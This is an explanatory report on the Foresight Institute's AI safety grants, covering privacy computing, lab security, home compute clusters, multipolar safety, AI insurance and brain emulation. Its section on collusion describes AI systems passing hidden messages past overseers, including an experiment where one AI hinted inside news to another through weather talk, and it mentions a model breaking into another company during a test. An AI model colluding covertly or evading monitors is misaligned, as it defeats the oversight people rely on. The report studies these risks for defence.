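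Even if proofs were free, they would cover only what the engineers specified. The seL4 proof leaves out complex functions such as memory management, which happen outside the microkernel. In September 2026 Trustworthy Systems was still presenting work on "time protection", which is meant to stop one program from inferring another's secrets from how long operations take. A harder problem is that nobody knows how to write a mathematical specification for "this model will not deceive its users", so formal verification can strengthen the computers around an AI model but can't yet establish that the model itself is safe.

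### Protecting data in use

Encryption protects a file while it sits on a disk or travels over a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt the file to process it. Whoever controls the computer can then read the file. By mid-2026 the Foresight Institute had included this problem in a funding area called Private AI, which also covered local hardware.

Confidential computing is currently the more practical approach. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a secure enclave, that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. It can also issue a signed statement identifying the program running there, which a remote user can check before sending any data. The user still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the protection can fail if someone finds a flaw in the chip.

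The alternative relies on mathematics and needs less trust in hardware. In a simple case of secure multi-party computation, Ana, Ben and Cal want to know their average salary without revealing their own. Ana earns $50,000, which she splits into three random-looking parts, such as $20,000, $45,000 and minus $15,000. She keeps one and gives the others to Ben and Cal, who split their salaries in the same way. Each person adds up the three parts they now hold and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total of the salaries, so everyone can work out the average, but no single part reveals what anyone earns. Ben and Cal could still work out Ana's salary together by subtracting their own from the total, so researchers sometimes add a little random noise to the result.

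Computing on private data without revealing it already works for modest calculations. Boston University's *How BU's Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable* describes a platform that contributed to a statewide analysis of wages in Massachusetts without revealing any employer's payroll. But a large AI model performs far more arithmetic than a wage survey. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) finds that homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, is too slow for such models by a factor of a thousand or more. Multi-party computation has similar problems, so the paper's design uses enclaves for now. Foresight's 2025 call listed "efficiency gains" among its priorities, which is reasonable given how slow these methods are.

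The grant with the clearest connection to AI safety went to OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. It supported OpenMined's partnership with Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which wanted technical infrastructure for safety research involving AI companies and governments. Outside inspection is difficult because a company does not want to show inspectors its model or its users' conversations, and inspectors do not want to show the company their test questions, since it could train the model to pass.

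*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes two ways OpenMined has dealt with this. In one, researchers study logs of how people use a system, which could reveal, for instance, whether a chatbot gives abusive answers. In the other, they bring their own data into a secure enclave. A government could then test a model with material that it has to keep secret for national security, and private auditors could protect the questions their business depends on. OpenMined had working systems by then, although it is unclear how much of the work Foresight paid for. The technology does nothing to make a company accept inspection.

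Mayank Varia of Boston University, who worked on the wage analysis, received a grant in 2026. According to Foresight Institute's *Mayank Varia*, he proposed a decentralised platform on which several parties can create training data together without giving up their privacy. Hospitals, for example, might build a dataset for a medical model without showing one another their patients' records. He also leads work on Boston University's Open Privacy-preserving Analytics Lab, a related software platform that combines enclaves with multi-party computation. The new platform could reduce the advantage of companies that hold large amounts of data. It is harder to see how it would reduce existential risk, the first thing Foresight says it looks for, since better medical data mostly improves medical AI.

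### Security against governments

Lisa Thiergart's project, the Security Level 5 Task Force, is about the largest AI companies. It is named after the top level (SL5) of a scale that rates how well a company protects its AI systems. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, explains that the scale is based on 38 distinct ways of attacking such a company and how feasible each would be. SL5 should withstand the most determined attacks by governments. The think tank says that the best current practice falls short of SL5, and that companies will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research unless they change course.

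The task force wants American AI companies to be able to adopt SL5 within one to three months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lisa Thiergart*. It does not expect them to adopt it at once, because the precautions would slow their work. Preparing early is worthwhile if a company might suddenly discover that it has built something too dangerous to let anyone steal, because it could not design and build a new kind of data centre in three months. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, reports that Thiergart's team has written the first SL5 standard and is building mock data centres. It says more than 100 specialists are contributing to the effort, which has a target date of 2028.

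These outputs are substantial, but only an unknown share of them can be credited to Foresight. Its list of past grantees gives names and organisations but not the purpose of each grant. The list includes Thiergart, Dawn Song of the University of California, Georgios Kaissis of the Hasso Plattner Institute and Naomi Brockwell of the Ludlow Institute.

### The case for owning the computers

In the autumn 2026 call, the Foresight Institute argues that open AI models, whose weights anyone may download, have improved so much that researchers no longer need closed ones, but that researchers lack their own hardware. A researcher who rents hardware exposes data to the provider, has to accept its price rises, and may lose access if the provider or a government decides that the machines have a better use. Foresight also makes the political argument that if people come to need AI to think and work,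 those without computing power will have little say over the future, and that owning hardware is the most secure way to have computing power.

The institute therefore wants designs for clusters that people can set up at home without expert knowledge. It also wants applicants to show how a business could sell the hardware widely and how owners could recoup its cost, for instance by selling idle computing time through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models.

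Foresight says that five companies hold 71% of the world's AI compute, to show how concentrated computing is. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, gives the same estimate for the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI converts different chips into a common unit based on their top speed, which is only a rough guide to their usefulness, and its data do not cover every owner. In another summary of its data, Epoch AI put the share at "about two-thirds".

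The estimate is sound enough for Foresight's purpose, but it measures who owns the chips, not who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. The five companies rent out part of their capacity, and OpenAI and Anthropic depend on them almost entirely for computing. So the figure supports the worry that a few owners could raise prices or refuse customers. It is weaker evidence that five companies decide what everyone does with AI, especially since they compete for customers.

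Whether owning a machine is cheaper than renting one depends mainly on how much it is used. Suppose, using round numbers rather than market prices, that a small cluster costs $60,000, lasts three years and needs $5,000 a year for electricity and repairs, for a total of $75,000. If an equivalent machine rents for $6 an hour, the owner breaks even after 12,500 hours of use, or about 48% of the three years. A researcher who needs the machine eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would use it for only 6,000 hours in that time and could rent for $36,000.

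If rents doubled, renting would cost that researcher $72,000, and the two options would be nearly equal. Foresight expects prices to rise, but if they fell, the owner's machine would lose much of its value. Selling idle time could also close the $39,000 gap if the owner earned roughly $2 an hour, after costs, on about 20,000 spare hours. The financial case for owning therefore depends on rising prices or reliable customers for a single researcher, and is much stronger for a group that shares a cluster and keeps it busy.

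This calculation leaves out some benefits of running models locally. A researcher can keep an open model unchanged and repeat an experiment, whereas a company can change a hosted model between experiments. Private medical or security data can also stay in the building. But a local cluster gives no access to leading companies' closed models, so inspectors who want to study those need something like OpenMined's systems.

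Owning a cluster also does little about the cost of training, the most expensive part of AI. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) agrees with Foresight that power over AI should be widely distributed, and worries that commercial incentives are concentrating it without anyone planning to. He notes that training a new leading model costs billions of dollars in total. A home cluster can run a model someone else has trained, but its owner still depends on a rich company or government to train good open models and give them away.

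### Attackers can own computers too

A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, refuse dangerous requests and close a customer's account, but nobody can do this to a person who runs an open model on their own machine. The blog Educated Guesswork argues that skilled attackers already take advantage of this, and that defenders should therefore concentrate on limiting the damage. If so, Foresight's clusters would add little to what skilled attackers can do. The greater concern is less skilled people, since the institute explicitly wants to lower the barriers for those without expertise, and a would-be criminal could also use a kit that is simple enough for any household.

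The plan to sell idle time on home clusters adds other difficulties. Owners would be running requests from strangers, and would be less able than a large company to notice if a customer was planning an attack. Customers would be trusting their data to a computer in a stranger's home, the kind of exposure that local computing is supposed to prevent. If many owners joined their machines into the larger community clusters that Foresight suggests, they might assemble a great deal of computing power that no regulator knew about.

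Foresight responds to such worries by arguing that centralisation is dangerous too, which is a fair point. A government or company that controlled nearly all computing power could abuse it, and restricting everyone's hardware to stop a few criminals would make that easier. But knowing that there are dangers on both sides isn't enough to decide how much openness to allow. Foresight does not say whether some models are too dangerous to run on unsupervised hardware, or who should decide.

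Thiergart's Foresight-funded work assumes that some models will be so dangerous that their weights need protection from foreign governments, while Foresight's local compute call assumes that the public should be able to run capable models at home. Both can be right if they apply to different models, but someone would then have to decide which models need protection and revise that decision as open models improve. Foresight could start with the clusters it funds, perhaps by requiring those that serve strangers to keep records of what they run. That would reduce users' privacy, although privacy is one of the main reasons to build the clusters.

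## What has it funded to keep a world of many AI systems safe?

The Foresight Institute has funded tests of whether AI systems can secretly collude, simulations of how many AI systems behave together, and software for role-playing workshops with decision-makers. In autumn 2026 it added calls for work on human control and on insurance against AI disasters. It funds this work because it believes a world with many AI systems is safer than one dominated by a single AI. The argument for this explains fairly well how strong parties restrain one another, but not why they would keep respecting much weaker people.

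### The argument of *Gaming the Future*

*Gaming the Future*, a book by Duettmann, Miller and Peterson that was online by July 2022, gives the fullest version of the argument. Miller is the Agoric researcher who also received a Foresight grant. Duettmann (2024) began publishing a simplified version on LessWrong in October, partly to give context for the institute's AI grants.

Duettmann argues that because people have never agreed on what a good future would look like, and AI systems may have even stranger goals, parties should deal with one another only when both consent. This rule works even if nobody settles that disagreement. People usually agree only to what they expect will benefit them, so voluntary dealings tend to make someone better off and nobody worse off.

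The next premise is that civilisation already works roughly this way among very unequal parties. A large company is far richer and better informed than any of its customers, but it usually has to persuade them to buy. In *2. Skim the Manual*, Duettmann (2025) argues that the results have been good. The share of people living on less than $1.90 a day fell from about nine in ten around 1820 to about one in ten in 2015. She calls civilisation a superintelligence that already serves human interests, because it combines far more knowledge than any one person has.

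The third premise explains why powerful parties keep to the rules. Duettmann borrows an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two people must each write down a share of $100 without talking, and get nothing if their claims add up to more than $100. Most will write $50, because each expects the other to see it as the obvious choice. This is called a Schelling point, and Duettmann thinks voluntary dealing has become one for civilisation. A party that is a small part of the world, unlike one that dominates it, has reason to uphold the rule even when it could gain by cheating, since a weaker rule would let everyone else cheat too.

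A single dominant AI would therefore remove the check that makes the rest work. Foresight Institute's *9. Welcome New Players*, the book's chapter on AI, adds an earlier danger: a government that believed a rival was about to build an AI able to take over the world would have reason to attack first, even if the belief was false. Duettmann and her co-authors conclude that people should extend the existing rules to many AI systems with different goals, and let those systems hold one another in check, rather than try to build one AI with the right values. Their model is the US Constitution, whose designers gave each official limited power and set institutions against one another because they did not count on officials being good.

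The argument could hold even if some of its history is wrong. For example, a dominant AI would still be hard to restrain if violence had not declined. The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which requires that no AI system or group of systems will pull far ahead and that humans will remain among the parties whose refusal matters.

Duettmann and her co-authors defend the second of these with the principle of comparative advantage. Even an AI that did everything better than people would gain by concentrating on what it does best and trading for the rest. The principle is sound, but it does not guarantee people a good wage. Suppose an AI system does ten times as much work per hour as a person in every job and costs 50 cents an hour to run. If its owners can add copies freely, no employer has reason to pay a person more than five cents an hour. People could still live well from land,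 shares or computers they owned, but only while AI systems respected their property.

The blogger Bayesian Investor makes a similar point with cats in *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022). Cats have been remarkably successful at getting humans to feed them, pet them and pay for their medical care. But humans also cooperate to have cats spayed, and cats can't influence that decision. In the blogger's view, Foresight worries about inequalities of power within human societies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI safety writer who rejects the multipolar approach, worries instead about inequalities more like those between humans and chimpanzees, where a better balance of power among humans does little for the chimpanzees.

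They also disagree about how bad a single ruler would be. In the 2022 text, Duettmann and her co-authors called any takeover by one power a scenario to "prevent at all costs". Bayesian Investor would much rather live under an AI dictator that shared Vladimir Putin's goals than be dead. This disagreement matters if dispersing power makes extinction more likely, because someone who puts avoiding a dictator above everything else will accept any increase in that risk.

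### Collusion among AI systems

AI systems can check one another only if they don't collude. Bayesian Investor notes that the US Constitution works partly because politicians have a limited ability to collude, and expects AI systems to be better at colluding. They may exchange information in richer forms than words and read one another's code.

Duettmann and her co-authors hope that people can use the same abilities. Suppose Alice and Bob want to share their work, but neither wants to go first. Each could have an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on their behalf) with instructions to hand over their part as soon as the other's arrives. If both agents' code is open, Alice and Bob can each check what the other's agent will do. But the Foresight Institute acknowledges that AI systems could make equally reliable agreements with one another and leave people out.

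They could also communicate without people noticing by hiding messages inside innocent-looking ones, which is called steganography. The book describes an experiment by Christian Schroeder de Witt of Oxford and colleagues, in which an AI giving investment advice had bad inside news about Microsoft. It was not supposed to reveal the news but was allowed to discuss the weather. When asked about Microsoft, it wrote about clouds on the horizon, and a second AI worked out the bad news and changed its investment advice. The weather is an easy topic for hinting at bad news, so this single example shows that AI systems can send hidden messages, but not that they often do.

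Foresight has funded a harder test, which it describes as testing whether agents can collude through hidden messages, and manipulate one another, while an overseer tries to catch them. The overseer makes this more informative than the weather experiment, because a code that fools a casual reader may fail against someone looking for it. The most useful result would be a measure of how much information agents can pass at a given risk of detection. The researchers also planned to study how AI models exploit others in negotiations. The project matches the work of Chandler Smith, a research engineer at the Cooperative AI Foundation, who describes himself in the foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* as a Foresight grantee working on multi-agent security and steganography. The institute has not published the project's findings on its grants pages.

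Another grant paid for methods of detecting collusion in large populations of agents from limited observations of their behavior. This is hard because honest agents often act alike. If two shops' pricing agents both raise their prices on Monday, they may have made a deal, or their supplier may have raised its prices on Sunday. Detecting collusion therefore requires knowing how independent agents would behave in the same conditions. Researchers can learn this in a simulation by rerunning it without the collusion, but they can't do the same with a real market.

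Schroeder de Witt has also written a review of the security problems that arise when AI agents interact, one of the few results the institute has reported from its grants. Such problems can occur even if every agent is safe on its own. For example, a shop's agent may rightly refuse to give a customer's address to a stranger but give it to a courier's agent, which then passes it on. An earlier grant from another funder, the Cooperative AI Foundation, helped the Oxford laboratory FLAIR hire him as a postdoctoral researcher.

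Bayesian Investor summarises Drexler's proposals for making collusion harder. A developer can have several different AI systems propose answers and several others criticise them, erase their memories between tasks, and tell each system only what it needs to know. One honest critic is enough to expose a bad answer. If each of five critics has a 20% chance of staying silent, and their failures are independent, all five will stay silent about one time in 3,000. If they are copies of one model and always fail together, all five will stay silent one time in five. Drexler's plan therefore needs critics that really differ, and these cost more to build. Bayesian Investor thinks the costs are bearable but doubts that a typical software developer would choose to pay them, and gives the plan a 50% chance of providing enough time to find something more stable.

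### Simulations, games and negotiation

The institute's first call for multi-agent work, in 2023, emphasised simulations and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One grant supported a computational model of competition and cooperation among AI systems, which researchers could use to test policies before anyone adopted them. They might simulate a rule that AI companies must share safety findings, first with three companies and then with thirty. The results depend on how the modellers think companies behave, so such a simulation is a poor way to predict the future, but it can show which assumptions matter. For example, if the rule works only when companies expect to be caught breaking it, a government would know to fund inspectors.

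Another project developed biologically inspired safety tests for AI agents that have several goals and share an environment. Animals are a useful model because they need enough food and water but gain little from unlimited amounts of either. An agent with similar needs would have less reason to take all the resources it could, which matters more when others need them too.

The institute also lists a grant proposal to maintain and improve the web application for Intelligence Rising, a workshop in which people from government, industry and universities act out how AI might develop. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed it. The workshop may teach officials how quickly an AI race can become uncontrollable, though it would be very hard to show that it changed a decision.

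Some grants fit this area only loosely. One researcher proposed to study agents that are part of the environment they act on, such as a program that can change its own code. The researcher planned to observe them in small, mathematically simple worlds before more capable systems discover the same possibility on the internet. This is a sensible precaution, but the danger would exist even with a single agent.

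By 2025 the Foresight Institute wanted practical prototypes more than theory. Its priorities included agents that find and enforce deals that benefit everyone involved, and AI tools that help groups discover what their members want. It also asked for safeguards against groupthink and the tyranny of the majority, which such tools could make worse. For instance, a tool that summarised a town's opinions might leave out a minority with strong views.

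The field has attracted much larger funders. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* lists Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA among the foundation's partners in the fund. The fund is more than three times the yearly budget Foresight announced in 2026 for all its subjects. Foresight can still pay for ideas too odd or too small for such a fund, but it is harder to argue that the whole area is neglected.

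### Boundaries as points of agreement

In its autumn 2026 call, *II. Coordination and accountability*, the Foresight Institute asks for work on "decentralized alignment", which means keeping capable AI systems safe without relying on a central authority. It wants agents that monitor one another, ways to verify agents' claims, and checks outside any single party's control. It hopes the structures that let agents cooperate can also contain the safeguards.

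The institute recommends an idea from the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch as one foundation for this. Cells have membranes, people have bodies and private thoughts, and organisations have property and confidential records. Critch suggests that agents can treat boundaries like these as Schelling points, and agree to respect them without agreeing on much else.

If two hospitals' AI agents share a computer network, Critch's approach requires them only to agree that neither will read or change the other's records without permission. They don't have to combine the hospitals' preferences, which would require someone to decide how much each patient's needs count against every other's. Once they agree, the agents can negotiate about sharing data or equipment, and if the talks fail, both hospitals still have what they started with. This protected fallback makes it safer to deal with a party whose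 goals are unfamiliar.

Boundaries are easiest to define inside computers, where the verified microkernel seL4 already enforces them between programs. Elsewhere it is often unclear where a boundary lies. Bayesian Investor asks whether waste heat from enough AI systems to warm the Earth would count as an involuntary interaction with the people living there. Persuasion is another hard case. If an AI sends someone a thousand different messages until one works, the person has consented, but not in a way most people would want the rule to protect.

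Duettmann and her co-authors accept that the parties must negotiate what counts as voluntary. This makes the idea more realistic, but it also means AI systems with much more bargaining power than people could draw the boundaries to suit themselves. A weak party's boundary is safe only if stronger parties have some reason to defend it.

### Human control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could also lose control without any AI breaking a rule. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions need people less and have less reason to listen to them. Each company that replaces its staff may be acting legally and sensibly, so the other parties have no wrongdoer to unite against.

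Checks and balances work by stopping one party from overpowering the rest, so the multipolar argument is strongest against a sudden takeover. They are a poor defence against a slow loss of influence caused by competition, because a hundred competing AI companies might automate the economy faster than a monopoly would.

The institute's call on human empowerment addresses part of this problem. It lists three cases in which people may have good reason to keep control of a decision. In the first, human control can be shown to improve the result, as when a doctor catches errors that a diagnostic system makes. In the second, human control is right in itself, even if the result is worse. Many people would want a human judge to pass sentence, for example, because someone should be answerable for it. In the third, people could not take back control once they had given it up, as with the power to shut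 down the systems that run an army. Outside these cases, the institute thinks insisting on human control may waste the benefits of AI.

It also warns against "oversight theatre", in which a human appears to be in charge but is not. A clerk who must approve 400 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and will probably approve nearly all of them. An employer could test for this by inserting obviously wrong decisions and counting how many the clerk rejects. The institute wants to fund ways to detect and repair this kind of oversight, and evidence on when human reviewers improve decisions and when they make them worse.

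These are practical questions that a small grant could help answer. But sorting decisions one at a time can miss a gradual loss of control. A hospital might let AI schedule its operations, then read its scans, then choose its treatments. Each step would be reversible at the time, so none would fall under the third case. Ten years later, the hospital might have no doctors left who could do the work. A good decision rule would have to consider the combined effect of many such steps, and the institute does not mention this in its call. Human empowerment is also one of the two topics for which the institute plans smaller grants, although that topic comes closest to the hardest objection to a multipolar world.

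### Races and insurance

Having many AI developers also makes slowing down harder. A company that delays a release for six months of testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each has reason to hurry even if all would prefer to be careful. An agreement to wait can solve this, but it is harder to reach with more companies. If each company has an independent 90% chance of accepting, two companies will reach an agreement 81% of the time, and ten will only about 35%.

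Duettmann and her co-authors reply that competition to build intelligence differs from an arms race, because it becomes a threat only when someone can use the intelligence to attack. They would therefore make people and computers much harder to attack, so that falling behind in AI would not be fatal. They regard the race as ordinary economic competition until military aims are involved. But governments already use AI for spying and plan for its use in war. Ordinary competition can also cause a disaster if a company releases something dangerous to win customers.

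Insurance might make carelessness more expensive for AI companies. An insurer that has to pay for an AI company's accidents will want to inspect the company, and will charge it less if it takes precautions. The Foresight Institute sees this as a "middle layer" between companies that police themselves and governments that regulate them. It complains that nobody was required to report it when a model broke into another company during a test, and that the US government put export controls on two models with little notice or explanation. The institute wants to fund ways for insurers to judge an AI company's security, testing and past incidents, and for outsiders to investigate without exposing trade secrets.

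The main obstacle is that the worst accidents would cost far more than any insurer could pay. Suppose an AI company has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm, and a precaution costing $100 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent an average of $500 million of harm a year (0.05% of $1 trillion), so it would be well worth buying.

But the insurer has only $20 billion. The precaution saves it an average of $10 million a year, so it can lower the company's premium by about that much. The company would lose its entire $60 billion value in the disaster, so its better odds of survival are worth another $30 million a year. The precaution would cost the company $100 million but be worth only $40 million to it, so the company will probably refuse. If the worst possible accident did only $5 billion of harm, the insurer could cover all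 of it and would have the right incentive to reduce the risk.

Adding capital helps only a little. The institute mentions mutual insurance, in which AI companies would cover one another's losses, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. If these raised coverage to $100 billion, the precaution would be worth $80 million to the company, which is still too little.

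Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose work the institute cites, has proposed a way around this. When a company's AI causes a smaller accident of a kind that could have been a catastrophe, courts would award punitive damages, meaning payments beyond the harm actually done. The company would then pay in advance for a disaster whose damages it could never afford. The economist Robin Hanson had also explored special liability for AI disasters.

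In the example, the company and its insurer could pay only $80 billion of the $1 trillion. The other $920 billion, at a 0.1% chance per year, is $920 million a year of expected harm that nobody would pay for. If near-misses happen in 10% of years, a court could recover that sum by charging $9.2 billion for each one, which the insurer can afford. If the precaution also halves the chance of a near-miss, from 10% to 5%, it saves an average of $460 million a year in punitive damages. With the original $40 million, the precaution is then worth $500 million a year to the company and its insurer, which equals the expected harm it prevents.

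The example works out neatly because it assumes that near-misses and disasters have the same causes. If a company could prevent the small accidents without making the large one less likely, it would do that instead. If the disaster came without warning, there would be no earlier case to bring. The court would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and if it chose 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the damages would fall by 90%.

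Weil's remedy would also face difficulty under American law, because courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that these should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the harm. If the near-miss did $200 million of harm, punitive damages of $9.2 billion would be 46 times that amount. Such large penalties would also give companies a strong reason to hide their near-misses, so the remedy needs the kind of outside incident reporting that the institute hopes to fund.

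## Why does it fund brain science as a form of AI safety?

The Foresight Institute hopes brain science can make AI safer by putting human-like minds on computers, connecting people's brains to machines, and helping researchers understand how AI systems work. The plan for human-like minds is the most unusual and the slowest. The institute asks its grantees for results within one to three years, but the leader of a survey it helped fund expects the first emulated human brain in the late 2040s, on optimistic assumptions.

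### A human mind as an alternative to AGI

In its autumn 2026 call, the Foresight Institute describes whole-brain emulation as a way to create a human-like intelligence that would be easier to align with human values and "capable of integrating with or competing against AGI". A faithful copy of a kind and sensible person would already have that person's conscience, whereas developers of ordinary AI have to instil values in a system that starts with none. If these emulations could be duplicated, they might supervise other AI systems or do urgent safety research.

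The word "competing" fits the institute's preference for a multipolar world. Emulations would add parties with a human outlook that are perhaps strong enough to compete with AI systems.

But human values don't guarantee good conduct. The institute supports checks and balances on the assumption that people with too much power will abuse it, and that would apply to an emulated person too. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical memo from 2026, argues that an emulation would face circumstances no human has faced, and that a slightly inaccurate one might behave like somebody drunk or insane. Even antidepressants and lost sleep change how people feel and learn. To compete with AGI, an emulation would also need to become far more capable than the person it came from, and changes that large might destroy the qualities that made it trustworthy.

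The Foresight Institute (2024) has also called emulations "interpretable alternatives to AGI". Researchers could inspect every simulated neuron, but they can already inspect every number in an AI model they control without learning why it gave a particular answer. They could also copy a brain without understanding it. The claim is more plausible if it refers to behaviour, since people have a lifetime of practice at guessing what other people want and when they are lying.

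### Interfaces between brains and computers

The institute has funded work on brain-computer interfaces in the hope of improving human thinking. If people could consult an AI system as easily as their own memory, progress in AI would make them more capable instead of leaving them behind.

Today's implants mainly restore lost abilities. One made by the company Neuralink reads signals through 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. Three people with paralysis had used it for more than 4,900 hours in total, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Their control of a cursor reached 8 bits per second, roughly one correct choice a second from 256 options. This is a large gain only for someone who can't move a mouse.

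Even with a much faster connection, a person would still think at human speed. If an AI system takes a minute to write a plan that a person needs a day to understand, the delay comes from reading and judgment, and an implant that moves a cursor faster would not shorten it. Implants that change brain activity would also give attackers a new target. In 2025 the institute asked for "secure and trustworthy" neurotechnology, one area where its interests in brain science and computer security overlap.

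### Brain science as a guide to AI

In 2025 the institute also asked for ways to use neuroscience to make AI more transparent. Neuroscientists often learn what a group of cells does by silencing it and watching what changes. Similarly, a researcher could switch off part of an AI model and see whether the model stops deceiving its opponents in a game. The institute was interested, too, in training AI models on recordings of people's brain activity and behaviour so that the models would act more like people.

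This work could produce results soon, because the AI models already exist. However, AI researchers have an easier subject than neuroscientists, because they can record every part of a model and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Nobody has recorded even 90% of the neurons in any animal's nervous system at once. AI researchers also already run experiments that switch off parts of models, so a grant has to offer something they lack.

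One of the institute's grantees, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording, has given a reason for caution. In 2017 he and Eric Jonas applied standard methods of brain research to a simulated microprocessor running three old video games. When they disabled its transistors one at a time, some of the losses stopped only one game. A careless researcher might have called these the "Donkey Kong transistors", although each only performs a simple operation that the game needs. The methods found patterns in the chip but did not explain how it worked, and they could mislead people about an AI model in the same way.

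### How whole-brain emulation would work

Ideally, researchers would first record how neurons respond to sights, sounds and movement while the animal or person is alive. After death, they would preserve the brain with chemicals and cut it into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick.

They would then photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Or they could use expansion microscopy, which soaks the tissue in a gel that swells it up to about twenty times its normal size. Ordinary light microscopes can then show the synapses, the connections between neurons. This method also lets researchers colour particular proteins, which electron microscopes barely reveal.

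Software next traces each neuron through the images, as a person might follow one wire through thousands of photographs of a cable. It sometimes splits a neuron or joins two separate ones by mistake, so people have to proofread its work. The finished map of connections is called a connectome.

To turn the map into a model, researchers write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs. The equations contain unknown numbers, such as the strength of a synapse or how soon a neuron can fire again. The map does not supply most of these numbers, so researchers adjust them until the model reproduces the recordings from the living brain. Different sets of numbers may fit the recordings equally well, but experiments that switch neurons on and off can help rule some out.

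A computer then runs the model in tiny time steps. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors, at about 1/120 the speed of a real brain. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, so they demonstrated what the computers could do but did not reproduce anyone's mind.

The last step is to test the model. Researchers can check its predictions against recordings they held back, give it a virtual body, or silence the same neurons in the model and in a real animal. Philip Shiu and colleagues ran some of these tests on a model built from a map of the fruit fly's brain. When they sent sugar signals to its taste neurons, the resulting activity resembled that of a feeding fly. But Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that most of the virtual brain was silenced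 during the test, and that the model could not fly, learn or court a mate.

Learning is an especially serious gap, because an emulated safety researcher would be of little use if it could not remember what it had recently read. Most brain models keep their connections fixed, and according to the sceptical memo, an emulation of this kind might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

### The cheaper approach

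Lo-fi emulation does not need a map, because researchers train a model directly on recordings of behaviour and brain activity. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a related study of mice watching films, which used 900 minutes of recordings from 67,000 neurons in the visual part of the brain. The trained model could predict how neurons would respond to films that were not in its training data, and the researchers could adapt it to new mice by retraining only some of its parts.

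Most lo-fi emulations would count as simulations under the same report's definitions. A simulation gives the same outputs as a brain, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it will probably invent an answer. Recordings of brain activity contain more information than a diary, so a lo-fi emulation should do better, but nobody knows by how much.

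This matters for safety because people would most want human judgment in unfamiliar situations, where a model trained only to predict past behaviour is least reliable. Language models already learn much about human values from books and conversations, so to justify its cost, lo-fi emulation would have to capture something people do not write down, such as a moment of doubt before agreeing to a request.

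### The State of Brain Emulation report

The clearest result of the institute's neurotechnology funding is the 2025 report by Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons, Isaak Freeman, Philip Shiu and Anton Arkhipov. The institute announced that it had funded the work. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a page from Schons's consultancy, MxSchons, lists the institute, Fieldcrest Ventures and MxSchons itself as the three funders.

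The report reviews research on worms, young zebrafish, fruit flies, mice and humans. It rates existing brain models from 0 to 3 on ten aspects of realism, and its data are published so others can check or update them. Schons says more than 3,500 hours of work went into his essay on the subject, including discussions with over 50 researchers. The report gives funders a shared set of figures, which the field had lacked. But fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so the authors had to rely heavily on experts who would benefit if donors gave the field more money.

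Their main conclusion is that the field lacks data more than it lacks computers or algorithms. The best recordings cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's roughly 300 neurons. Complete maps of neural connections exist for worms and flies, but the largest detailed map of mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain. In a similar piece of human brain, researchers had fully proofread only 104 neurons out of some 16,000 cells.

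The paper recommends that researchers first emulate animals with fewer than a million neurons, to learn which biological details matter. Schons thinks this could take three to eight years and about $100 million. In larger brains, light cannot reach deep enough to record every neuron, so researchers would have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry. Nobody has shown that this will work.

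### What it would cost to map a mouse or a human

A simple estimate multiplies the number of neurons by the cost of mapping each one. A mouse has about 70 million neurons and a human about 86 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm map cost $16,500 per neuron, while recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons are larger and have more branches, and Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 for each one.

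| Cost per neuron | Whole mouse brain | Whole human brain |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (proofreading a mouse neuron now) | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 (recent work on small animals) | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $12.50 (mouse proofreading if AI cuts the cost 80-fold) | $875 million | $1.1 trillion |
| $1 (projection for about 2030) | $70 million | $86 billion |

At $1,000 per neuron, a $100,000 grant would pay for proofreading 100 mouse neurons, so it makes sense for the institute to ask for cheaper methods instead of maps.

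PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google Research, reduces human proofreading about 80-fold, according to Schons, which is the cut shown in the table. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, makes tracing easier by giving neurons different combinations of 18 proteins, so software can recognise separated pieces of the same cell. In a small part of a mouse's brain, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as a method with a single colour. The projection of about $1 per neuron comes from *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the report, and assumes progress continues.

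Even the current cost of mapping a mouse brain is uncertain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated $7–21 billion for proofreading, or $100–300 per neuron, plus $200–300 million for imaging. Schons now thinks a first map could cost between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars if proofreading becomes almost automatic.

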